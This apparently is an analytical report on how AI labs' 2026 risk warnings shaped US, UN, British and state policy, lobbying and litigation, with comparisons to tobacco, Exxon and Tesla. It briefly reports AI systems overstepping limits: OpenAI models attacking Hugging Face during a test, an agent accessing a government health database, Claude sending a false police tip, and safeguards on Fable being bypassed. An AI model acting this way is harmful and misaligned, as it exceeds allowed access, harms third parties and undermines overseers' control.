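The US government's strongest response to an AI lab in early 2026 followed a product launch. Anthropic released Claude Mythos in April but at first withheld it from most of the public, fearing that people would use it for cyberattacks. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model (Fortune, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). Bessent told a conference that the model was "very powerful" and that some banks had better cybersecurity than others.

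The White House took longer to settle on a policy. Trump called off an AI order in May, then signed one in early June. According to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), the order directed agencies to strengthen their networks and invited labs to voluntarily give the government access to new models 30 days before release. It also ruled out using the order as the basis for mandatory licensing. But later that week, the government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own staff, for two weeks.

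These events are the strongest evidence that a lab's warning can influence government. Officials described the same danger Anthropic had and acted within weeks. But Anthropic had also built a model that could find weaknesses in widely used software, and officials may have been reacting more to that ability than to the company's statements about it. Withholding the model was costly for Anthropic, which probably made the warning more credible.

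When OpenAI admitted in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, was among the first lawmakers to respond, demanding mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. He had already called for legislation to slow AI, and a bipartisan group in Congress had drafted the Great American AI Act, which would make leading developers disclose risks (Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026)). In Kingdon's terms, the attack strengthened the problem stream when the policy stream already contained proposals.

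AI safety researchers had predicted such an incident for years, but Kahn and Forlini write that many people dismissed the predictions as hypothetical or alarmist. Some experts thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make policymakers act. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge suggested that the attack might not lead to regulation on its own, but noted that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed American regulators.

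### Washington in September 2026

Congress did not respond strongly until September. On September 10 Hawley, by then chairman of a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. A day later, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat as saying Congress should "act with urgency".

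Amodei's essay could not have caused these inquiries, because it appeared later, on September 12. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic on September 8, and the Associated Press thought lawmakers seemed to be responding partly to him. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Hawley used the recent warnings about existential risk to support the inquiry. But both senators' requests concerned the attack, which OpenAI had disclosed seven weeks earlier. Congress's usual August recess, which ends after Labor Day (September 7 that year), could also explain the delay. Coxon's post may have prompted Hawley to act that week, or it may only have given him a good quotation for a letter already in preparation.

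The timing of the most radical bill is similarly ambiguous. Bernie Sanders and Casar proposed to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. The Associated Press reported that Sanders announced the bill the week Coxon resigned, but Common Dreams, a progressive news site, dated the announcement to the week before. A poll supports the earlier date. On September 9, the day after Coxon resigned, Data for Progress published its survey of more than 1,300 likely voters on the proposal, which would have taken some time to prepare and conduct.

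Sanders used the warnings to argue for the bill. Common Dreams reported that he wrote that AI's own builders "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". The executives' statements were useful to Sanders and Casar, both critics of the industry, because a warning from the industry itself is harder to dismiss than one from its opponents. Neither needed an executive to persuade them that AI companies required regulation.

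Legislators also got much of their information from people outside the labs. For a private Senate briefing planned for September 16, Sanders invited Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack (Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify at a hearing on September 30 (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The witnesses included a law professor, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, and the heads of METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models.

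OpenAI influenced the hearing even though Altman was absent, because METR knew about the attack from an investigation that OpenAI had invited it to conduct. A lab can affect what legislators hear by deciding how much to show outsiders. Senator Andy Kim worried that companies may never report many incidents publicly.

The senators largely accepted that the danger was real, but they disagreed about what to do. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried that slowing down would help China. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents run out of control. More warnings about extinction would not settle that disagreement, because it depends on what China would do.

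The obvious route for broader AI legislation was the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz. Cruz had favoured light regulation, and in 2025 he had backed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. By mid-September 2026 the committee was holding bipartisan talks on AI, which OpenAI supported more strongly than any other lab did, but *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found no agreement on what to pass. Cruz's role illustrates that attention is a poor predictor of law, because a committee chairman who takes AI seriously may still prefer a weak federal rule that overrides stronger state ones.

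### "The Hoax Buster"

President Trump paid close attention to the warnings and rejected them. On September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) describes the posts as a response to calls for oversight by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. Trump had met Altman in Dallas the week before, so he had access to a lab's views.

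Trump had reacted very differently to Mythos, although both episodes involved Anthropic and a claim that AI was dangerous. The danger in the spring was a cyberattack on banks. The Treasury secretary took it seriously, and the remedy placed little burden on the industry. In September, the danger was human extinction and the proposed remedy was slower development, which Trump thought would give China the lead. The comparison suggests that officials respond more readily to a specific risk they already know how to manage. But the September warnings also came weeks before an election, and Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic.

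Other Republicans questioned the executives' motives. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that Republicans in Congress dismissed the warnings as a money grab. In October Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" shortly before Anthropic's share sale (Stan, *'Panic-inducing'*, 2026). Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had earlier accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that only large labs could meet. These politicians treated the warnings as advertising or lobbying, which would explain why more warnings from the same people did not persuade them.

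It is harder to say whether the warnings made AI a more partisan subject. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a 2025 study by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, traces how AI policymaking in the United States became partisan after appearing bipartisan early on. That process therefore began before the warnings of 2026. State voting records also show that Democrats have been more likely than Republicans to support bills that protect consumers from AI. Hawley remains a prominent exception.

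Republican voters were less hostile to regulation than Trump was. In the Data for Progress poll, 68% of likely voters supported the Sanders–Casar proposal, including 63% of Republicans. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll summarized by Political Wire (2026), most voters also said that the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough. Trump could disregard these voters with little political risk as long as few of them based their vote on AI.

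### The United Nations and Britain

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). This is one of the few counts of official attention that cover most of the world. However, the earlier session was two months before ChatGPT's release, so the increase reflects everything that has happened in AI since. Speakers raised accountability and fair access to AI as well as the danger of losing control.

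A more specific sign is that on September 23 the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Council had first met on AI in July 2023, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark briefed it. This time Amodei told the Council that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly (BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and a fast system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

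France called the meeting, and the executives' warnings were not its only reason. The UN's scientific panel had just described the Hugging Face attack. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The executives put their proposals directly to the 15 members. But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the US can veto any binding resolution.

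The British government again chose international talks over legislation. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, disclosure and independent checks. In September a parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Three years after the Bletchley summit, Britain had an institute that tests models but no dedicated AI law.

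### What three states require

American states have gone further. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises those assessments and any role outsiders played in them. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

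New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar but adds an annual independent audit from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster says this is the first such requirement in any state. The audit matters because the other two laws mostly rely on companies to describe their own conduct accurately.

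These laws do little to help people find out how often a chatbot gets a drug dose wrong. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gives harmful advice to thousands of people separately might not qualify. The public will also see only part of what the labs disclose, because incident reports go to the state, which will publish anonymised summaries.

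Companies may not have to report even some frightening incidents. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began during a test, so lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI had to report it.

### Where the laws came from

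The clearest precursor to all three laws is SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers to prepare safety protocols, be able to shut down their models and hire outside auditors. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded the narrower SB 53 to follow it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 too, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that made it less strict and closer to California's law.

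The September 2026 warnings came too late to influence any of this. So did the attack on Hugging Face, at least for California and New York. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 that same month, but legislators had almost certainly voted before they could have heard about the attack, because their main session normally finishes at the end of May.

Earlier warnings from the labs may have contributed to SB 53 through advocacy groups. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement in 2023, and its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047 the following year. The group could show legislators the statement's famous signatories, who included the heads of three leading labs. This link between the labs' warnings and SB 53 is plausible but indirect, because SB 1047 was vetoed and a panel of experts then contributed to the later bill. The group might also have campaigned for SB 1047 without the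 executives' signatures.

Company endorsements came late. Anthropic backed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, days before the final vote, when most of the text was settled. Its support may have made it easier for Newsom to sign a bill that others in the industry disliked. Some labs' lobbying has contradicted their public warnings.

The labs had a more visible influence on the content of the laws. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks at the Seoul summit, Bletchley's successor, in May 2024. In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislature acknowledged that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently. The law thus made an existing practice mandatory, which was easier than inventing a new requirement and less threatening to the companies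 that already followed the practice.

Laws on everyday chatbot use have a different history. In the autumn of 2025, California passed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, campaigned for the law with the senator who wrote it.

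## What do companies gain or lose by warning?

A bereaved mother did more to bring about California's companion chatbot law than the AI labs did. The labs' most prominent warnings have been about catastrophe, and critics argue that these warnings serve the labs by advertising how powerful their products are, drawing attention away from the harm the products already do, and leading to rules that large companies can meet more easily than small ones. The labs reply that they have asked for regulation for years and that their warnings make them enemies. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and a company could easily gain in one way while losing in another.

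### Warnings as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype". As Horning explains in *The postman always rings twice*, it describes critics who accept technology companies' extravagant claims and so end up promoting them. For example, if a company boasts that its advertising software can control what people buy, a critic who warns of mind control accepts the boast and gives the company free publicity. A critic who doubts that the software works gets less attention.

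Vinsel directed the idea at critics, but others have applied it to companies that issue warnings themselves. The introduction to Vice's podcast episode with Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, described predictions of technological ruin as something people tell you "when they're selling something".

The argument that warnings help sell a product is strongest when the dangerous ability is also the selling point. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software, an ability a cybersecurity company would pay for.

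Some security experts read OpenAI's July 2026 announcement about Hugging Face as publicity. Marcus Hutchins, a well-known hacker, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. He thought the real story was that OpenAI had tested its models recklessly and monitored them badly. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected to the claim that the model "went rogue" because it shifted blame from the people who ran the experiment to the software. Heather Ceylan, the security chief of the software company Box, wrote that OpenAI got to show off a frightening ability while presenting itself as responsible.

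These are reasonable readings of the announcement, but they don't show that OpenAI gained anything. The company also exposed itself to a Senate investigation and had to admit that it had missed the attack for days. It then paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

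### Customers and investors

No published study seems to have measured whether a lab's warnings bring in customers or investors. The nearest evidence on investors is from *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026). Shen grouped the subjects of 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025 into types of risk, then measured how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected news about each type. A risk is "priced" if investors demand a higher return for holding shares that are sensitive to news about it.

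Of the four types of risk Shen could track, only misinformation was reliably linked to stock returns. After standard adjustments, the shares most sensitive to it returned about half a percentage point more a month than the least sensitive. But coverage in this category peaked mainly when governments made AI policy, so investors may have cared more about regulation than about false information. The method also produced no measure for failures of AI systems themselves, the category closest to the labs' warnings about losing control. Shen studied news from all sources, not statements by companies.

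Warnings might also win a company media attention, but Anthropic had received little of it by 2025. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* covers 12,000 articles from that year. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%, while Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Amodei 4%. Carma, which sells media monitoring, also found that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had not brought it substantially more favourable coverage than its rivals received. ChatGPT was much better known than Claude, so the comparison can't show how much coverage Anthropic would have received without its warnings. The figures also predate the warnings of September 2026, which drew far more attention.

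Anthropic's commercial success also doesn't settle whether warnings work as advertising. By August 2026 its annualized revenue was $65 billion, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025, but Kahn attributes this partly to demand for its coding tools. Corporate buyers can measure how well a tool writes code, and may not care about its maker's views on extinction risk. Researchers could test the advertising theory by showing corporate buyers the same product description with and without a warning, and asking what they would pay.

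### Who speaks in AI news

According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in September 2026, Sarah Shoker, a former OpenAI team leader, thought unproven threats were drawing attention away from other issues, including the environmental effects of data centres, hacking incidents, mass surveillance and the use of AI in war. Companies can divert attention in this way only if they already influence what journalists cover.

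AI companies have had press attention for years. *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a 2018 Reuters Institute study by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share from academia and six times the share from government.

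*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024), a later case study, found an even larger share. In a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology, and only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. The newspaper also tended to call industry insiders "experts" without qualification, while presenting academics and campaigners as sceptics or "outside" experts. The study covered only one newspaper over three months, and "commercial technology" includes many people who have never worked at an AI lab.

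Studies of news coverage suggest that companies have mostly used their access to journalists to promote AI rather than to spread alarm. The British study found that coverage often repeated self-interested claims about AI's value. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (Nielsen) cites a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive coverage with an economic focus. A newer study, *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), however, found that three leading American newspapers were generally cautious and wrote more about AI's current effects than about speculative futures. Their coverage was more positive when only developers or sellers discussed their own tools.

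### Which risks get covered

Fairly little of the news coverage of AI's harms has been about extinction. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to classify those effects. The table shows the share of these articles that covered each of six categories of effect. An article could count in more than one category.

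| Category | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, toxic speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

The period includes the extinction statement of May 2023 and the Bletchley summit, so extinction evidently didn't dominate coverage even when executives and governments were discussing it. But the figures are approximate. The language model classified some other categories too poorly for the researchers to use them, and they could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. A front-page article also counted the same as one few people saw.

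These shares don't rule out displacement. If an editor has room for one AI story a day, a story about extinction may replace one about surveillance even though extinction is a small category overall. The shares are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, as is Hoes and Gilardi's finding that individual readers don't lose sight of present harms, but a weaker version could still be true.

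Evidence since then is mixed on the subjects the Associated Press listed. Josh Hawley used the warnings of September 2026 to support his investigation into one of the hacking incidents, so the warnings did not end attention to those incidents. Local opposition to data centres was higher that month than in March. No one seems to have measured whether stories about surveillance or military AI became rarer. A researcher could count such stories in the same outlets in the weeks before and after Amodei's essay, and ideally in earlier periods with no major warning.

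Over-reliance on AI, unsafe use and loss of human autonomy matter more for users but receive little attention. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers sorted news coverage from six countries into seven categories. The category combining these risks was the least covered, at 9.3% of articles. Strauss and colleagues had found that AI companies published very little about similar risks. Over-reliance rarely produces a sudden event for journalists to report, which could explain the low coverage without any effect from talk of extinction.

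### Rules that suit large companies

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and urged companies to be open about what they were building, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

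Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns of this among technology companies generally, because those that call for regulation often help to write it and can "convert public fears into private moats".

Suppose that complying with an AI law costs every developer $10 million a year. A company with $65 billion in revenue would spend about 0.015% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%. The large company would lose a competitor at little expense to itself. Sacks, as a venture capitalist, has his own interests here, but that doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

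Amodei answered in an August 2026 post that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or spending on training is below a set level. The main duties in California's SB 53, for instance, apply only above $500 million in revenue. In the example, the start-up would pay nothing, and a company just over the threshold would pay 2% of its revenue. An exemption like this removes most of the advantage that Sacks describes, but the very largest labs are still better off than a rival that has just crossed the threshold.

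A large lab can also gain from a law that requires what it already does, as SB 53 did with safety frameworks, because competitors that don't yet do it then have to start. Such a law may still be good policy, since legislators often copy an industry's better practices.

### What the companies asked for

Official lobbying records are a poor guide to whether companies support the regulation they call for in public. Federal lobbying reports show which bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent overall, but the company doesn't have to disclose which side it took. Letters to legislators and submissions to governments are more informative.

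| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Argued in 2022 that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk | – |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Asked for weaker enforcement, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" |
| Limits on state AI laws, 2025 | Asked the White House for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation | Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year freeze |
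| California's SB 53, 2025 | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Endorsed it |

OpenAI mostly asked for lighter rules, which contradicts the simplest version of the capture theory and some of the company's own statements. In June 2023, *TIME* magazine revealed OpenAI's lobbying on the EU law, a month after Altman had asked the Senate to license the most powerful models. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". By September 2026, he was again calling for independent tests before release.

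Altman could have had honest reasons for these changes. A federal licence for a few extremely powerful models differs from a European law that covers many ordinary uses, and someone can favour regulation but dislike a particular bill. But a company that supports regulation in general and resists most specific bills gets credit for responsibility while giving up little.

Anthropic's actions match its words more closely, though it also sought changes to SB 1047 that made the bill less of a burden on Anthropic. Before cautiously backing the bill, it asked California to drop a proposed new agency and to limit the state's power to sue companies before any harm had occurred. Legislators largely agreed. The changes may also have made the bill more workable, as Anthropic argued.

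OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Because this money went to opposite sides, accusing "the AI companies" as a group of using fear to obtain regulation makes little sense.

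Weak rules may be the more common result of industry influence. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way companies exert influence. A warning about extinction could set the agenda if it led legislators to write laws about rare catastrophes and neglect everyday harms. SB 53's focus on catastrophes is consistent with that worry, although California also regulated companion chatbots the same year.

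### Enemies in government and among the public

Warning has brought Anthropic political opposition. *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, Bloomberg, 2025) describes Sacks's attack as the latest sign of frustration that had been building for months. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A company seeking only favourable treatment from the Trump administration would have had good reason to sound more optimistic.

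Some investors think the warnings have hurt the whole industry. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, a technology investor, blamed Amodei for the public's hostility to AI and for some of the opposition to data centres. Klingebiel similarly called the backlash "self-made", since people are unlikely to support a product when they hear that it is dangerous and will take their jobs. Amodei replied that neither he nor any other AI leader was the main cause. He blamed a "crisis of trust" and the industry's failure so far to deliver the benefits it had promised.

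The polls fit Amodei's view better than Baker's, since Quinnipiac found no clear rise in pessimism after the September warnings and opponents of data centres mostly cited electricity costs. But Baker may be partly right. In the May 2024 experiment, a single article on AI's dangers reduced support for developing AI, so years of similar messages could have had some effect that surveys can't isolate.

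If warnings do increase hostility, every AI company faces it, including those that stayed quiet, but the company that issued the warning may keep most of any benefit to its reputation. This would explain why competitors and their investors object so strongly to Amodei's statements, whether or not they are true.

### The November 2026 lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). One plaintiff, the consumer group Public Citizen, called the case a "landmark lawsuit" when announcing it.

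The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets courts order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's use of their property, such as computer systems. A private party can sue under this law only if it has lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI.

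Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) makes the companies' own words central to its case. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and the passage on insurance in Anthropic's prospectus. The plaintiffs agree with the companies about the danger, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

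A company's public statements about risk are useful to a plaintiff because they show what the company knew. A court is more likely to blame a company for a danger it foresaw than for one nobody foresaw, and a chief executive who has publicly described the danger can hardly deny having foreseen it. Incident reports are useful for the same reason. The plaintiffs cite the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, an incident Anthropic itself disclosed.

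A company lawyer could advise executives to stop estimating the probability of disaster, researchers to keep alarming results out of email, and everyone to describe incidents as briefly as the law allows. The public would then know less about the same danger. American courts recognise a similar problem with repairs. If a shop fixes a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, partly because shops might otherwise leave steps broken. That rule doesn't protect an executive who issues a warning.

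Staying silent also carries legal risks, because companies must disclose important risks to investors, and a manufacturer that fails to warn customers of a known danger can be liable for the harm that follows. Fear of lawsuits may therefore reduce voluntary statements, such as essays and interviews, much more than required disclosures such as prospectuses. It could also improve notices to users, because a clear and specific warning can help a company defend itself in court. A general statement that AI might end humanity would not help a company defend itself if its chatbot recommended the wrong drug dose.

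The lawsuit also gives companies less reason to avoid candour than it might seem to. Mark Zuckerberg has used much milder language than Amodei, referring to "safety concerns" and the need to keep control of superintelligence, but the plaintiffs quoted him and sued Meta anyway. A company that goes quiet now also cannot withdraw what it said in 2015. Courts have not yet decided whether the plaintiffs' theory is valid, and three weeks after the filing it was too early to see any change in how executives talk. If the case succeeds, or even just becomes expensive, companies will have more reason to say less.

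### Sincere and useful

A company's warning about AI risk can be both honest and self-serving, just as a locksmith who warns about burglary may be truly worried and also sell more locks. The company's financial interest is a reason to check its evidence, but it doesn't make the warning false.

Some evidence suggests that the labs' leaders mean what they say. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI model to sell at the time. Jacob Coxon said that executives sounded more frightened in private than in public, the opposite of what you would expect if the fear were only marketing.

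A company founded out of sincere fear of AI can also come to benefit from warning about it. Its founders may emphasise safety, hire researchers who share their worry and attract customers who want a careful supplier. Each warning then supports the business, even if nobody at the company intends it to. The Associated Press described something similar in September 2026, reporting that the labs treated Coxon's resignation as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders.

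Self-interest may influence which dangers a sincere executive discusses. Amodei's warnings about catastrophe helped take him to the UN Security Council, while an accurate figure for how often Claude gives dangerous medical advice would mainly interest patients and their lawyers.

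## What have silence and disclosure done in other industries?

Cigarette companies faced a similar choice in the 1950s, when an accurate account of their product's danger would mainly have interested patients and their lawyers. In December 1953, soon after researchers showed that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met to plan a joint response. The next month they ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. In it they denied there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to fund research.

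### Tobacco

Documents released in later lawsuits show that people inside tobacco companies privately took the link between smoking and disease seriously. In a 1969 memo, an executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote, "Doubt is our product." In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades about disease and addiction.

Comparing what the tobacco companies knew with what they said shows that they deceived the public, but not how the deception affected smokers' beliefs. Gallup found that the share of Americans who believed smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. The companies denied the link throughout that decade, so their denials did not stop people from learning about it. More people might have known by 1958 without the denials, but almost every American had been exposed to them, so there is no unexposed group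 for comparison.

A change in broadcasting rules provides better evidence that information affected smoking. From 1967, American regulators made broadcasters that ran cigarette advertisements give free airtime to anti-smoking messages. The number of cigarettes smoked per adult fell by about 7% between 1967 and 1970. In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, effective January 1971. Broadcasters then no longer had to carry the opposing messages, and smoking per adult rose for the next three years. States were also raising cigarette taxes in the late 1960s, so the messages probably didn't cause all of the fall.

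Researchers have measured deaths from smoking very well, but they can only infer how many of the people who died would have quit, or never started, if tobacco companies had been honest.

### Exxon's climate projections

Exxon's scientists quantified the warming they expected, so the company's private knowledge can be compared more exactly with its public statements. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists. In 12 of these, dating from 1977 to 2003, they found 16 temperature projections that they could check against later observations.

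Between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with the warming that followed, depending on the method and on whether the researchers counted each scenario separately. The company's scientists projected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, which matched the projections of academic and government scientists within the margin of uncertainty. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match. The company's own models averaged 72%, while the projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

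In public, however, Exxon's executives stressed uncertainty. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still emphasising uncertainty about its main causes. In an earlier study, from 2017, Supran and Oreskes found that the great majority of the company's internal documents and scientific papers acknowledged that humans were warming the planet, while most of the public communications they examined promoted doubt.

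The company published some of this knowledge, as five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers that any climate scientist could read. But publishing a result in a journal while executives contradict it on television does little to inform the public. An AI lab could do much the same by reporting a failure in a system card while promoting the product as reliable everywhere else.

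Supran and Oreskes disclose in their paper that they have given expert advice in some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their oil shares. Their involvement is a reason to look carefully at which public statements they selected, but other researchers can check the temperature comparison themselves.

Supran and colleagues compared Exxon's statements with its science, but did not measure how those statements affected what the public believed. Other companies, campaign groups and politicians also promoted doubt about climate change, so Exxon's share of any public confusion is unknown. A similar study of an AI lab would compare the lab's internal test results and incident logs with what it told users at the time. Outsiders mostly lack those records, and Exxon's emerged only decades later.

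### "Autopilot"

A company can also mislead people through a product's name. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, reported a survey about five systems that steer and control speed but need the driver's constant attention (*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019). Participants heard only the systems' names, without the makers' names or any description. Each answered questions about two randomly chosen systems.

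For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for any other name. Drivers were also more likely to think they could safely read, text or look at the scenery with Autopilot, and 6% thought they could take a nap, compared with 3% for the other systems.

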